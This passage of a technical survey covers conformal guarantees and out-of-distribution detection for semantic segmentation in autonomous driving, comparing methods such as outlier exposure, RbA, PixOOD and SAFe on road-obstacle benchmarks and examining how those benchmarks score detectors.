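This approach is less sensitive to calibration than the expected-cost rule. Luo and Zhou note that only the ranking of pixels matters, so if a network consistently outputs 0.02 instead of 0.10, the procedure finds a lower threshold. Somebody still has to make a value judgement in choosing $\alpha$. With two classes and calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.1 is equivalent to treating a missed person as nine times as costly as a false alarm.

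The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, because a system can meet any limit on missed pixels by marking the whole image. Good overlap with the true object is harder to guarantee. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation*, note that sometimes no single threshold gives a high enough IoU on enough calibration examples. Their method outputs several alternative outlines, at least one of which should fit the object well with the chosen probability. A planner would then have to decide how to use them.

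### Margins around a mask

Mossina and Friedrich's method needs only the predicted mask, without any probabilities. For each calibration image, it widens the mask step by step until the mask covers a required share of the true object, and records the number of steps. The conformal ranking then determines how many steps to widen every new mask.

For outlines of polyps (growths in the bowel), covering 90% of the object in 90% of images took about 6 steps and enlarged the mask by a quarter. Covering 99.9% in 95% of images took 69 steps and made the mask almost five times as large. For some coverage targets, the margin was much smaller than the region marked by a probability threshold. For example, to cover 99% of the object in 90% of images, the margin enlarged the mask by a factor of 1.8 and the threshold by a factor of 9.

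A margin is less suited to pedestrians the network has overlooked. Mossina and Friedrich acknowledge that it must be very large to reach missed areas far from the predicted mask. If the network predicts no person at all, there is no mask to widen. A probability threshold can still find a child labelled as road, provided the network gave "person" some probability there.

### An average, not a promise for each scene

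Conformal risk control guarantees a limit only on the average error across images. A system could meet a 10% limit on ten images with one pedestrian each if it found nine pedestrians completely and missed the tenth entirely.

Luo and Zhou measured how much coverage, the share of polyp pixels a method finds, varies from image to image. They used 798 colonoscopy images, with 70% for calibration and 30% for testing, and repeated the random split 100 times. With a target of 90%, the standard method's coverage averaged 90.0%, but the coverage of individual images differed from the target by an average of 15.7 percentage points.

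Three successive steps reduced this gap. Choosing the smallest region that contains a fixed share of the image's total predicted probability lowered it to 14.3 points. Calibrating the probabilities first lowered it to 11.3, because this method depends on their actual values. Using separate thresholds for images with different amounts of predicted polyp lowered it to 10.1. No method can remove the problem completely, because a useful guarantee for every possible image is provably impossible without assumptions about the data.

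An average over pixels can also hide a missed person. If a nearby adult covers 10,000 pixels and a distant child 200, missing the child adds only 2% to the share of missed pixels. The method works with any bounded error measure that cannot rise as the marked region grows, so engineers could count missed people instead of missed pixels. They could also calibrate each class separately, because a limit on missed pixels across all classes does not limit them for the "person" class. Even a guarantee for "person" would not cover children or any other group separately.

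Fu and Chen apply this idea to hazards instead of pixels. They created about 1,000 driving scenarios in a simulator and calibrated four types of risk separately: collisions, obstacles, interactions with other road users, and hazards hidden from view. For each object, their system predicts a risk score for each of the next eight time steps. If the conformal limit for a given risk type and time step is 0.3, a score of at least 0.7 counts as risky, a score of at most 0.3 counts as safe, and anything between is ambiguous. They report fewer unnecessary braking alerts. Because the system makes decisions about objects at future moments, its output is closer to what a planner needs than a label for each pixel.

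### When the new images are different

All these guarantees require the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent random samples from the same conditions are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames usually are not, because they show nearly the same scene. Thousands of frames from a few drives therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images. To account for this, Fu and Chen keep all the frames of a scenario in the same part of their data.

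Domain shift breaks the assumption that operating conditions resemble those in the calibration set. Suppose an engineer calibrates a threshold of 0.1 on clear days, when 8.8% of person pixels fall below it. At night the network may assign people much lower probabilities, and 30% of their pixels might fall below the same threshold. The guarantee would no longer apply, and the system would give no warning of this because it has no labels with which to count its misses.

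Engineers could calibrate separate thresholds for night, rain and fog if they had labelled images of each and the car could recognize the conditions. Fu and Chen instead update their limits continuously, but this requires feedback on whether earlier predictions were right. A car gets some feedback when a hidden pedestrian steps into view, but it often gets none about a person it never detected.

A conformal set drawn from the 19 Cityscapes classes cannot contain the true label of the mattress on the road, even if the set includes all 19, because Cityscapes has no class for it.

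## Scoring pixels for objects the network has not seen

Calibration, decision rules and conformal sets are limited to the 19 known classes. With an anomaly score, a detector can mark a mattress on the road as "something else" by flagging every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold.

Many of the methods below were tested on the same images. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with two parts. The obstacle track has 327 images of roads in Switzerland and Germany with 31 kinds of obstacle, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Only pixels on the road are scored. Obstacles make up about 0.3% of these, so random scores would give an average precision (AP) of about 0.3%. The anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web in which larger objects, such as animals, can appear anywhere. An older dataset, LostAndFound, shows small obstacles on German streets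 in images that look much like those in Cityscapes.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest scores need only the logits $z_k$ or the softmax probabilities $p_k$:

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = -\max_k z_k, \qquad E = -T \ln \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

$E$ is the energy, which *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) derives from the denominator of softmax. A higher energy means the input is more likely to be unknown. With $T = 1$, $E$ is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains. All three scores are based on the assumption that a network responds more weakly to things it has not learned.

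In the table, pixel A is the road pixel from the earlier examples, and pixel B has the same logits minus 5.

| Pixel | Road | Sidewalk | Car | 16 other classes | Softmax score | Entropy | Maximum-logit score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 each | 0.10 | 0.52 | −6 | −6.1 |
| B | 1 | −2 | −3 | −5 each | 0.10 | 0.52 | −1 | −1.1 |

Both pixels have a 90% probability of road, so no score computed from the probabilities can distinguish them. The maximum logit and the energy both mark B as more unusual. If A shows asphalt and B shows the mattress, only these two scores can detect the mattress.

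However, ordinary training does not guarantee that familiar pixels get higher logits. Cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when all logits shift by the same amount. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that the average logit is often similar for known and unknown inputs, but that unknown inputs have a flatter shape, with a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. The paper therefore uses the gap between the highest logit and the average of the rest as its score. That gap is 5.7 for both A and B, so the shift does not affect this score either. The score weights all the losing classes equally, whereas softmax confidence depends mostly on the runner-up. It is therefore unclear how much of the maximum logit's advantage comes from the shift and how much from the shape.

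Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit because similar classes share probability. Suppose a pixel on a van gets a logit of 6 for both car and truck and 0 for every other class. Its softmax score is 0.51, which suggests an unknown object, but its maximum logit is as high as that of pixel A. The same thing happens at the border between two segments, where the softmax confidence dips as the predicted class changes, while the maximum logit can stay high.

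Replacing the softmax score with the maximum logit improved detection in two tests. One used simulated streets containing 250 models of unfamiliar objects. The other used real photographs, with every image of a motorcycle, bicycle or train removed from the training data. Average precision (AP) rose from 6.6% to 10.6% on the simulated images and from 3.7% to 5.4% on the real ones. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, fell from 33.7% to 26.5% on the simulated images and from 24.5% to 14.0% on the real ones. Both scores still produced many false alarms along borders.

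Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić point out in *Dense Open-set Recognition with Synthetic Outliers Generated by Real NVP* that temperature scaling can reduce that problem. Border pixels usually have two high logits and many low ones, a pattern that overlooked unknown objects don't share. For example, a border pixel with logits of 6, 6 and seventeen zeros has a confidence of 49%, and so does an unknown pixel with logits of 2.85 and eighteen zeros. At a temperature of 2, the border pixel drops to 35% and the unknown one to 19%, so a threshold can separate them.

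### Outlier exposure

Logit scores depend on a habit that the network was never trained to have. Outlier exposure trains it directly, using stand-in objects that belong to none of the known classes. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, took these from COCO, the collection of everyday photographs. They excluded every photograph with a person, car or other Cityscapes object, which left 46,751. The training loss has one part for each source of images:

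$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\underbrace{\big(-\ln p_y\big)}_{\text{Cityscapes pixels}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\Big(-\tfrac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19} \ln p_k\Big)}_{\text{COCO pixels}}$$

Each part is an average over its pixels. The first is ordinary cross-entropy. The second has its minimum, $\ln 19 = 2.94$, when all classes have the same probability, which also maximizes entropy. It would be 5.5 for a COCO pixel with the logits of pixel A, so training makes the network less confident that such a pixel is road. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk continued training an already trained network for only four passes through the 2,975 Cityscapes images, adding 297 random COCO images in each pass, with $\lambda = 0.9$.

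Pixels of known objects can also have high entropy, so a second step removes false alarms. It groups neighbouring high-entropy pixels into segments and uses meta classification, as in MetaSeg, to decide whether each segment contains an unknown object. Together, the two steps made 52% fewer detection errors than the best baseline.

Shoeb and colleagues measured the effect of the training alone by using their DINOv2 network without the meta classifier. All values are percentages.

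| Score | Obstacle track, AP | Obstacle track, FPR95 | LostAndFound, AP | LostAndFound, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 42.7 | 4.3 | 60.2 | 12.9 |
| Softmax entropy | 42.7 | 4.3 | 36.9 | 14.9 |
| Entropy after outlier exposure | 81.5 | 1.0 | 85.4 | 1.2 |

Outlier exposure roughly doubled the AP of entropy on both datasets, a far larger gain than switching to the maximum logit, which helped only on LostAndFound. Outlier exposure also lowered the network's mean IoU on the known classes by about two points. That is a considerable loss, because a car encounters pedestrians and other cars far more often than objects such as mattresses.

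Detection performance depends heavily on the choice of stand-ins. The void classifier tested by Chan, Lis and colleagues learned from the unlabelled regions of Cityscapes and reached an AP of 9.2% on the obstacle track, compared with 85.1% for entropy maximization with COCO. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk found the unlabelled regions too uniform and too specific to Cityscapes. Diverse stand-ins are not sufficient on their own. PEBAL, which trains the network to give stand-in objects a high energy, reached only 5.0% on the same track.

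An object in the training data is no longer unseen. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether such objects are "still truly OoD" and warn that a network may overfit to them. The COCO images contain cats, for instance, and some of the test images contain dogs. However, a detector that learned from cats and then found dogs would still be useful in a car, and the test images come from separate datasets. The more serious worry is that a detector might miss an object that resembles nothing in COCO. A high score on 31 kinds of obstacle is little evidence that it would find such an object, and Shoeb and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied how the choice of stand-ins affects detection.

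Many later methods cut objects out of COCO and paste them into street scenes. Pasted objects often have the wrong lighting and unnatural edges, as Hendrycks and colleagues observed, and a network can learn to detect those flaws instead of the object. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that pasting also teaches networks to look for unusual textures. A traffic cone or a rubbish bin has a familiar texture, but it is still a hazard in the driving lane. They therefore made 6,000 training images by moving objects from the background of Cityscapes scenes onto the road. Their network reached an AP of 96.6% on the anomaly track and 90.6% on the obstacle track. On a subset of LostAndFound it reached 77.8%, well below the best method in their comparison. They attribute this to the network's reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

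Grcić and colleagues train a second network to generate image patches that stand in for unknown objects, instead of using real ones, and paste these into the street scenes. One part of the loss rewards patches that resemble the training data, and another rewards patches for which the segmentation network assigns equal probability to every class. These two goals conflict, so the generator produces patches at the edge of the training distribution. Generating the patches removes the bias towards any particular collection of objects.

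### Rejected by all

Mask2Former, which classifies whole masks, offers a different kind of score. It produces a fixed number of masks. Mask $i$ has a value $m_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 at each pixel $x$, and probabilities $p_i(k)$ for the 19 classes plus "void". The score of class $k$ at a pixel is

$$q_k(x) = \sum_i p_i(k)\, m_i(x)$$

The method called "rejected by all" (RbA) adds these up over the known classes only:

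$$\text{RbA}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{19} \tanh\big(q_k(x)\big)$$

Tanh keeps each class's contribution below 1, however many masks overlap at the pixel. Suppose a mask has a value of 0.95 at an asphalt pixel and a 98% probability of being road. Then $q_{\text{road}}$ is 0.93 and RbA is −0.73. At a mattress pixel, the road mask might have a value of 0.05, while a second mask has a value of 0.9 but a 90% probability of being void and a 5% probability of being car. Then $q_{\text{road}}$ and $q_{\text{car}}$ are both about 0.05, and RbA is −0.09, close to its maximum of zero.

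The score depends on the road mask leaving a hole where the mattress is. If the mask covers the mattress, the mattress gets the same −0.73 as the asphalt. Outlier exposure makes such holes more reliable. Shoeb and colleagues found that it raised RbA's AP on the obstacle track from 87.9% to 95.1% and cut FPR95 from 3.3% to 0.08%. They also found that it lowered mean IoU by 2.5 points, compared with 1.6 for entropy maximization. RbA depends on how Mask2Former's decoder works, so engineers cannot easily transfer it to other networks.

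Other methods use the same architecture differently. EAM combines the scores of masks and pixels, and UNO builds on it by training an extra output for unknown objects. Maskomaly needs no further training. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes how Maskomaly starts with a high score everywhere and lowers it wherever a confident mask of a known class covers the pixel. It then raises the score wherever mask 31, 32, 49 or 83 is active, because these masks happened to respond to unusual objects. The mask numbers apply only to that one trained network, so anyone who retrained it would probably have to search for new ones.

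### Rebuilding the scene

Some methods look for objects that a model cannot reproduce. Image resynthesis works in three steps:

1. The segmentation network produces its label map.
2. A generative network paints a new street scene from the label map alone.
3. A third network compares the painted scene with the photograph and gives a high score where they differ.

If the label map shows the mattress as road, the generator renders asphalt there, and comparing its image with the photograph reveals the mattress. The generator does not receive the photograph, so it cannot copy the mattress from it. An ordinary autoencoder, which compresses and restores an image, can reproduce much of an unfamiliar object. Hendrycks and colleagues tried one on their simulated streets and got an AP of 2.2%, lower than that of the softmax score.

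The weakness of this approach is that the reconstruction can be poor even where there is no unknown object. Grcić and colleagues note that generating a realistic street from a label map is difficult. A label map does not record the colour of a car, the writing on a sign or a patch of fresh tar, so the generated scene will differ from the photograph in all these places. The comparison network has to learn which differences to ignore, and Chan, Lis and colleagues identify this network as the limiting component. On the obstacle track, image resynthesis reached about 37%, while SynBoost, which also gives the comparison network the uncertainty of the segmentation, reached about 70%.

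Restricting the task to the road makes it easier. Road inpainting erases a piece of the road, fills it in from the surroundings and checks whether the original looked different. It reached an AP of 52.6%, but its FPR95 was 47.1%, so it gave some obstacles almost no score. DaCUP instead learns what roads look like, and uses inpainting to remove false alarms in areas that match their surroundings. Its AP of 81.5% is the highest of the reconstruction methods in Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, and it needs no stand-in objects. All these methods are slow because they run several networks in sequence.

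### Density and likelihood ratios

Density methods estimate how common a pixel's features are among known objects. They take the feature vector $v$ that a network computes for a place in the image and estimate its probability density $p(v)$ from the training data. A low density means an unusual pixel. A popular tool for this is a normalizing flow, an invertible function $f$ that learns to turn the complicated distribution of features into a simple bell-shaped one, $p_U$. The density then follows from

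$$\ln p(v) = \ln p_U\big(f(v)\big) + \ln \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\right|$$

where the last term corrects for the stretching and squeezing that $f$ does.

Embedding density, one of the earliest such detectors, scored an AP of 61.7% on LostAndFound but 0.8% on the obstacle track. The Mahalanobis distance, an older method that measures how far the features lie from the average of each class, fell from 55.0% to 20.9%. Chan, Lis and colleagues attribute both drops to domain shift. LostAndFound has streets like those in Cityscapes, but the obstacle track includes snow, dirt and several road surfaces. The features of a snowy road are rare in Cityscapes, so the detector flags the road as unknown.

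Density has another, more basic flaw. Grcić and colleagues cite studies in which generative models gave simple unknown images a higher likelihood than complicated familiar ones. A density model also cannot distinguish a rare example of a known class, such as an odd-looking lorry, from an object of an unknown class.

A likelihood ratio deals with part of this by asking a comparative question:

$$s(v) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{out}}(v)}{p_{\text{in}}(v)}$$

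Here $p_{\text{in}}$ describes known objects and $p_{\text{out}}$ describes stand-ins for unknown ones. Suppose a patch of snowy asphalt and a mattress both have a density of 0.001 under $p_{\text{in}}$, so a plain density model gives them the same score. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.0001 for the asphalt and 0.01 for the mattress, the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ separates them, at 0.1 for the asphalt and 10 for the mattress.

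UEM, which uses this ratio, reached 94.4% on the obstacle track. It puts the detector in a separate module and leaves the segmentation network unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy on the known classes. In the UEM experiments, modelling the densities explicitly worked less well (88.3%) than training a classifier to estimate the ratio. UEM still needs stand-in objects to learn $p_{\text{out}}$, so the earlier objections to them apply here too.

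A later method, LR, applies the ratio to features from Segment Anything (SAM), a large model that outlines objects when given a prompt such as a point. LR reached 92.0% on the obstacle track and 83.7% on LostAndFound. But its FPR95 on LostAndFound is 100%, so it cannot detect 95% of the obstacle pixels without flagging the entire road. Shoeb and colleagues note that SAM outlines only what it is prompted to outline. An obstacle that no prompt touches therefore gets no mask, which may well explain the high FPR95.

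### Frozen features: PixOOD and SAFe

Several recent detectors leave a large pretrained model unchanged and build a small statistical model on its features. PixOOD is the best-known of these and needs no stand-in objects. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe its steps:

1. A frozen DINOv2 model divides the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and computes a feature vector for each.
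2. A small network turns each vector into a logit for every known class $c$.
3. A clustering algorithm has summarized the training patches of each class as 1,000 prototypes. PixOOD measures the distance from the new patch to the nearest prototype of each class.
4. For each class, the logit and the distance form a pair of numbers. PixOOD computes how likely this pair is for a known patch of the class, compared with an unknown one. Call this ratio $r_c$.
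5. A lookup table gives $F_c(r_c)$, the share of known patches of class $c$ whose ratio is no higher.
6. The anomaly score is

$$s = 1 - \max_c F_c(r_c)$$

If 60% of road patches have a ratio no higher than the new patch's, its score is at most 0.4. A mattress patch might look less typical than 99.5% of the patches in each class, which gives a score of at least 0.995.

With the lookup table, an engineer can choose a threshold by deciding how many false alarms to accept, without any examples of unknown objects. A known patch scores above 0.99 only if it falls in the bottom 1% of every class, including its own. By construction, this happens to at most 1% of the patches used to build the table. As with conformal limits, the calculation holds only while new images resemble the old ones. A 1% rate would still mean more than 100 false alarms in a full Cityscapes image, which contains more than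 10,000 patches.

PixOOD reached 88.9% on the obstacle track and 85.1% on LostAndFound, where it ranked first in Shoeb and colleagues' comparison. It reached only 68.9% on the anomaly track, with an FPR95 of 54.3%. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) add in *SAFe* that the coarse patches make small objects hard to locate. A distant obstacle ten pixels wide, for example, fills only part of one patch.

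SAFe, published in September 2026, combines frozen features with normalizing flows and the third version of SAM:

1. Two frozen DINOv3 models compute features. One is a transformer, which relates all parts of the image to one another, and the other is a convolutional network, which preserves local detail. Together they provide three feature maps.
2. For each map, a normalizing flow estimates $p(v \mid y)$, the density of the features for a given class $y$. The flows learn from Cityscapes patches in which one class covers more than 90% of the area.
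3. Weighting each class by its frequency $P(y)$ gives the overall density, $p(v) = \sum_y p(v \mid y)\,P(y)$.
4. SAFe puts the three maps on a common scale, adds them and reverses the sign, so that a low density becomes a high score.
5. SAM 3 receives a regular grid of points and outlines whatever it finds at each of them. SAFe averages the score inside each outline, so that all parts of an object get a similar value.
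6. SAM 3 then receives the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky". Every pixel it marks in response gets the lowest score in the image.

SAFe reached an AP of 95.5% and an FPR95 of 0.04% on the obstacle track without training on any stand-in objects. Its AP on the anomaly track was 95.9%. The pretrained features seem to account for much of the improvement over older density methods. Averaged over three smaller datasets, a single flow reached an AP of 51.9% with a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs and 68.7% with the same architecture trained with DINOv3. Conditioning the flow on the class it was modelling added 10.7 points, and combining the three maps raised AP to 82.5%.

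On small obstacles from LostAndFound, the two SAM 3 steps raised AP from 60.4% to 81.3%, but they also raised FPR95, where lower is better, from 2.5% to 11.0%. Most obstacles became easier to detect, but a few became almost undetectable. The last step could be part of the reason. If SAM 3 includes a flat piece of cardboard in its "road" outline, SAFe gives the cardboard the lowest possible score. The results also vary by dataset. On one set of road images from the newer ISSU benchmark, RbA reached 79.1% and SAFe only 58.8%, although both had trained on images from the same source. SAFe also takes 7.7 seconds per image, so for now it shows what is achievable offline.

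"Unseen" has a weaker meaning for these methods. The flows and prototypes are fitted only to Cityscapes, but the frozen model beneath them was pretrained on an enormous image collection that probably included mattresses, sledges and stuffed toys. Pretraining used no labels for these objects, so it differs from outlier exposure. An object that was also missing from the pretraining data could be harder to detect than those in the benchmark.

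### Scores that use language

Yan and Elger use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to check possible obstacles on the road. They draw a polygon around the Mask2Former road mask and look for gaps inside. Each gap could be an obstacle, but it could also be a car, so CLIP measures how well the image patch at the gap matches 19 phrases, one per Cityscapes class, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If any class gets a probability above 0.8, the patch receives an anomaly score of 0.05. Otherwise it receives 0.99.

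CLIP turns its similarities into probabilities with softmax, so with only 19 phrases it has the closed-set problem too. A mattress that matches "car" badly and every other phrase even worse could still get a high probability for "car". Yan and Elger therefore allow extra phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road", which can receive that probability instead. A gap in the road mask that CLIP recognizes as a person also gets a low anomaly score. This is correct because a person is a known class, but if the segmentation network had missed the person, the system would discard CLIP's detection. To avoid this, a vehicle would need to pass CLIP's classification to the planner.

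VL4AD compares image features with text descriptions of known and unknown concepts. It reached 92.9% on the anomaly track but 78.7% on the obstacle track. Delić and colleagues criticize its dependence on a hand-written list of concepts. Mu and colleagues object that such models do not represent where things belong, so a cone gets the same score at the roadside and in the lane.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *OoDDINO*, point out that a low threshold applied to the whole image covers the entire object but also flags much of the background, while a high one leaves only fragments of the object. Their system uses a text-guided object detector to draw boxes around suspicious objects, then applies one threshold inside the boxes and a different one outside. It can be used with other pixel scores, and Mu and colleagues list it at 94.5% on the obstacle track.

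### The ranking on road obstacles

The table shows selected results from Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, in percent, ordered by AP on the obstacle track. A dash means the method is not in their LostAndFound table.

| Method | Type | Stand-in objects in training | Obstacle track, AP | Obstacle track, FPR95 | LostAndFound, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density | Density | No | 0.8 | 46.4 | 61.7 |
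| Ensemble | Uncertainty | No | 1.1 | 77.2 | 2.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Uncertainty | No | 4.9 | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| PEBAL | Energy | Yes | 5.0 | 12.7 | – |
| Maximum softmax | Uncertainty | No | 15.7 | 16.6 | 30.1 |
| Image resynthesis | Reconstruction | No | 37.7 | 4.7 | 57.1 |
| DaCUP | Reconstruction | No | 81.5 | 1.1 | 81.4 |
| Entropy maximization | Uncertainty | Yes | 85.1 | 0.8 | 77.9 |
| RbA | Masks | No | 87.9 | 3.3 | – |
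| PixOOD | Frozen features | No | 88.9 | 0.3 | 85.1 |
| UEM | Likelihood ratio | Yes | 94.4 | 0.1 | 81.0 |
| RbA | Masks | Yes | 95.1 | 0.1 | 79.3 |

The large differences are real, but the order of the top methods means little. SAFe's 95.5% is only 0.4 points above RbA, and Mu and colleagues list another method, MultiShiftSeg, at 95.3%. They also list RbA at 91.8%, so the two published figures for RbA differ by more than the gap between first and fifth place. The ranking also changes with the dataset. RbA leads Shoeb and colleagues' table for the obstacle track but comes seventh on LostAndFound, where its FPR95 is 22.6%. When Shoeb and colleagues count whole obstacles instead of pixels, LR does best on the obstacle track.

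The figures at the bottom need more caution. The results for maximum softmax, dropout and the ensemble come from the 2021 benchmark paper, which used segmentation networks of that time, while the leading methods use much larger and newer models. Shoeb and colleagues' own DINOv2 network reached 42.7% with plain softmax entropy. Brosch and colleagues list 28.4% for entropy among the older baselines, so a better network alone may add about 14 points. Nobody in this comparison tested dropout or an ensemble on a modern network. The ensemble also does almost as badly on LostAndFound, where the streets look familiar and a single network reaches 30.1% with its softmax score. This suggests a problem with that particular ensemble or the way it computed its score, so the 1.1% is weak evidence about ensembles in general.

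### Why general uncertainty does badly here

Even on a modern network, entropy without outlier exposure reaches only half the AP of the best methods, mainly because entropy is meant to be high wherever the label might be wrong, not only on unknown objects. On a road, that includes kerbs, shadows, worn markings, puddles and everything far away. A network that is uncertain in these places may be working correctly, but each one is a false alarm for an obstacle detector.

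Obstacles are rare, which makes this much worse. Suppose an image has a million road pixels, 3,000 of which belong to an obstacle. A score that flags 80% of the obstacle and 2% of the remaining road correctly flags 2,400 pixels and wrongly flags about 20,000, for a precision of 11%. An ordinary uncertainty estimate could therefore be useful for predicting segmentation errors and still have low precision when used to detect obstacles.

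The network can also make the opposite error and misclassify the obstacle itself with high confidence. A grey mattress shares colour and texture with asphalt, and ordinary training never penalizes the network for labelling it as road. All members of an ensemble can make the same mistake.

Unfamiliar conditions also cause false alarms. Dropout did slightly better than maximum softmax on the anomaly track (28.9% against 28.0%) and on LostAndFound, and Hendrycks and colleagues also found that it had a slightly higher AP on both of their datasets. It fell far behind only on the obstacle track, which includes snow and varied road surfaces. A plausible explanation is that the dropout passes disagreed about the road as much as about the objects on it.

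Entropy maximization uses the same formula as plain entropy but ranks far higher. Its training data include both roads and stand-in objects, so the network learns to keep entropy low on the road and raise it on things that don't belong there. Entropy therefore works well for this task after such training, but poorly after ordinary training.

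## What the benchmarks for unknown objects measure and leave out

A benchmark for unknown objects consists of labelled images and a rule for scoring a detector against them. On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the best detectors now exceed 95% average precision (AP). How relevant that score is to driving depends on which objects the images show and which pixels are scored.

### The main datasets

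To build these benchmarks, researchers place unknown objects on real roads, paste them into existing images or collect photographs from the web. The table lists the main benchmarks. Scores exclude void pixels, as in Cityscapes.

| Test | Size | Kinds of unknown object | Origin | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, filtered | 1,043 images | 7 | Staged | Road only |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 images | 7 in the validation set | Staged | Whole image except void |
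| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 images | 12 | Pasted | Whole image except void |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 327 images | 31 | Staged | Road only |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 100 images | 26 | Web photographs | Whole image except void |
| Spotting the Unexpected | 8,022 lidar scans | Buckets, chairs, surfboards and others | Mostly staged | Labelled points within 50 m |

The original LostAndFound test set has 1,203 images, filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. It labels children and bicycles as unknown obstacles. Chan and colleagues removed the images with these labels because Cityscapes contains both. The remaining 1,043 images contain 1,709 labelled objects. The images are video frames from 12 scenes, so many of these objects are repeat views of the same objects from slightly different distances. The average object covers 0.08% of the image, or about 1,700 pixels.

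Fishyscapes relabels some of the LostAndFound recordings. It also labels buildings, trees and other known classes beside the road, and marks anything that is neither a known class nor an unknown object as void. Fishyscapes Static pastes cows, sofas and aeroplanes into Cityscapes scenes. Shoeb and colleagues left it out of their survey because it could favour detectors trained with pasted objects. A third part, Fishyscapes Web, regularly changes its pasted objects so that nobody can tune a detector to a fixed set.

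The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 388 labelled obstacles, each surrounded by road, in eight scenes. Its labels are secret, and researchers submit their results to a server. Another 85 images show night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but Chan and colleagues excluded them from their experiments because they differ too much from Cityscapes.

Thirty-one kinds of obstacle are far fewer than a car could meet on the road, although the number is large for this field. Even if the 31 were a random sample of all possible kinds, a detector that found every one of them could still miss up to 9% of kinds, at 95% confidence. Chan and colleagues warn against reading their scores as safety guarantees.

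Two newer benchmarks, OoDIS and ISSU, add other kinds of label. OoDIS outlines each unknown object separately in the images of SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes Lost and Found. ISSU, published in 2025, has its own training images and labels both known classes and unknown objects in the same test images. With most older benchmarks, researchers have to measure accuracy on known classes with a different dataset, usually Cityscapes, so they cannot check whether a detector that finds a mattress also wrongly flags the pedestrian next to it as unknown.

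### Scoring the road or the whole image

In LostAndFound, obstacles make up 0.12% of the pixels and normal road 15.3%. The other 85% are not scored, so a detector could flag every house and tree as an obstacle without lowering its score.

De Martino and colleagues measured how much the evaluation region matters by scoring the same small version of PixOOD twice on LostAndFound. On the road region, the model reached an AP of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8%. On the whole frame, AP fell to 0.2%, barely above the 0.12% that random scores would give, and FPR95 rose to 70.5%.

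They attribute the collapse to false alarms off the road. The FPR95 threshold depends only on the obstacle pixels, which are all on the road, so it is the same in both tests. At that threshold, the detector flags 1.8% of the road, or about 5,800 pixels per image. For the overall false-positive rate to be 70.5%, it must also flag about 83% of the pixels off the road.

The whole-frame test is somewhat unfair because it counts some correct detections as errors. De Martino and colleagues treat the LostAndFound labels as complete, but according to Chan and colleagues, the dataset labels only obstacles and the road surface. When the "ignore" label is removed, all other pixels therefore count as normal. For example, the test penalizes a detector for flagging a wheelie bin on the pavement, even though the detector is right because Cityscapes has no class for bins.

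AP is very sensitive to such labelling mistakes. Suppose the obstacles cover 0.12% of the frame, unlabelled bins and garden furniture cover 1%, and a perfect detector scores both equally highly. Only about 11% of the flagged pixels would count as correct, so AP would also be about 11%.

Missing labels cannot explain most of the FPR95, however. Fishyscapes marks about 19% of the pixels in its validation images as void. If the share is similar here, and PixOOD flagged all of those pixels, they would account for about 19 of the 70.5 percentage points. The other 50 or so would be false alarms on buildings, vegetation, sky and other known things.

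Fishyscapes Lost and Found is a fairer whole-image test. The next table compares scores on its 100 validation images with road-only scores on LostAndFound, all in percent. The results come from Chan and colleagues, Shoeb and colleagues and, for PixOOD on Fishyscapes, Delić and colleagues.

| Detector | AP, road | AP, whole image | FPR95, road | FPR95, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 30.1 | 5.6 | 33.2 | 40.5 |
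| Embedding density | 61.7 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 42.2 |
| Image resynthesis | 57.1 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 29.8 |
| Entropy maximization | 77.9 | 44.3 | 9.7 | 37.7 |
| SynBoost | 81.8 | 64.9 | 4.6 | 30.9 |
| PixOOD | 85.1 | 40.6 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

Every detector does worse on the whole image, but the two sets of images differ, and obstacles make up a smaller share of the scored pixels in Fishyscapes, which by itself lowers AP. PixOOD loses only half its AP, so the 0.2% is a poor estimate of what it achieves on whole images in general. The smaller network and the scenes may each be part of the reason.

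De Martino and colleagues also tested PixOOD on whole frames of railway scenes with obstacles added by computer. Its AP was between 40% and 47%, depending on image resolution, and its FPR95 was at least 30%. The labels again cover only the added obstacles, so a whole-frame test with incomplete labels does not always produce a low AP.

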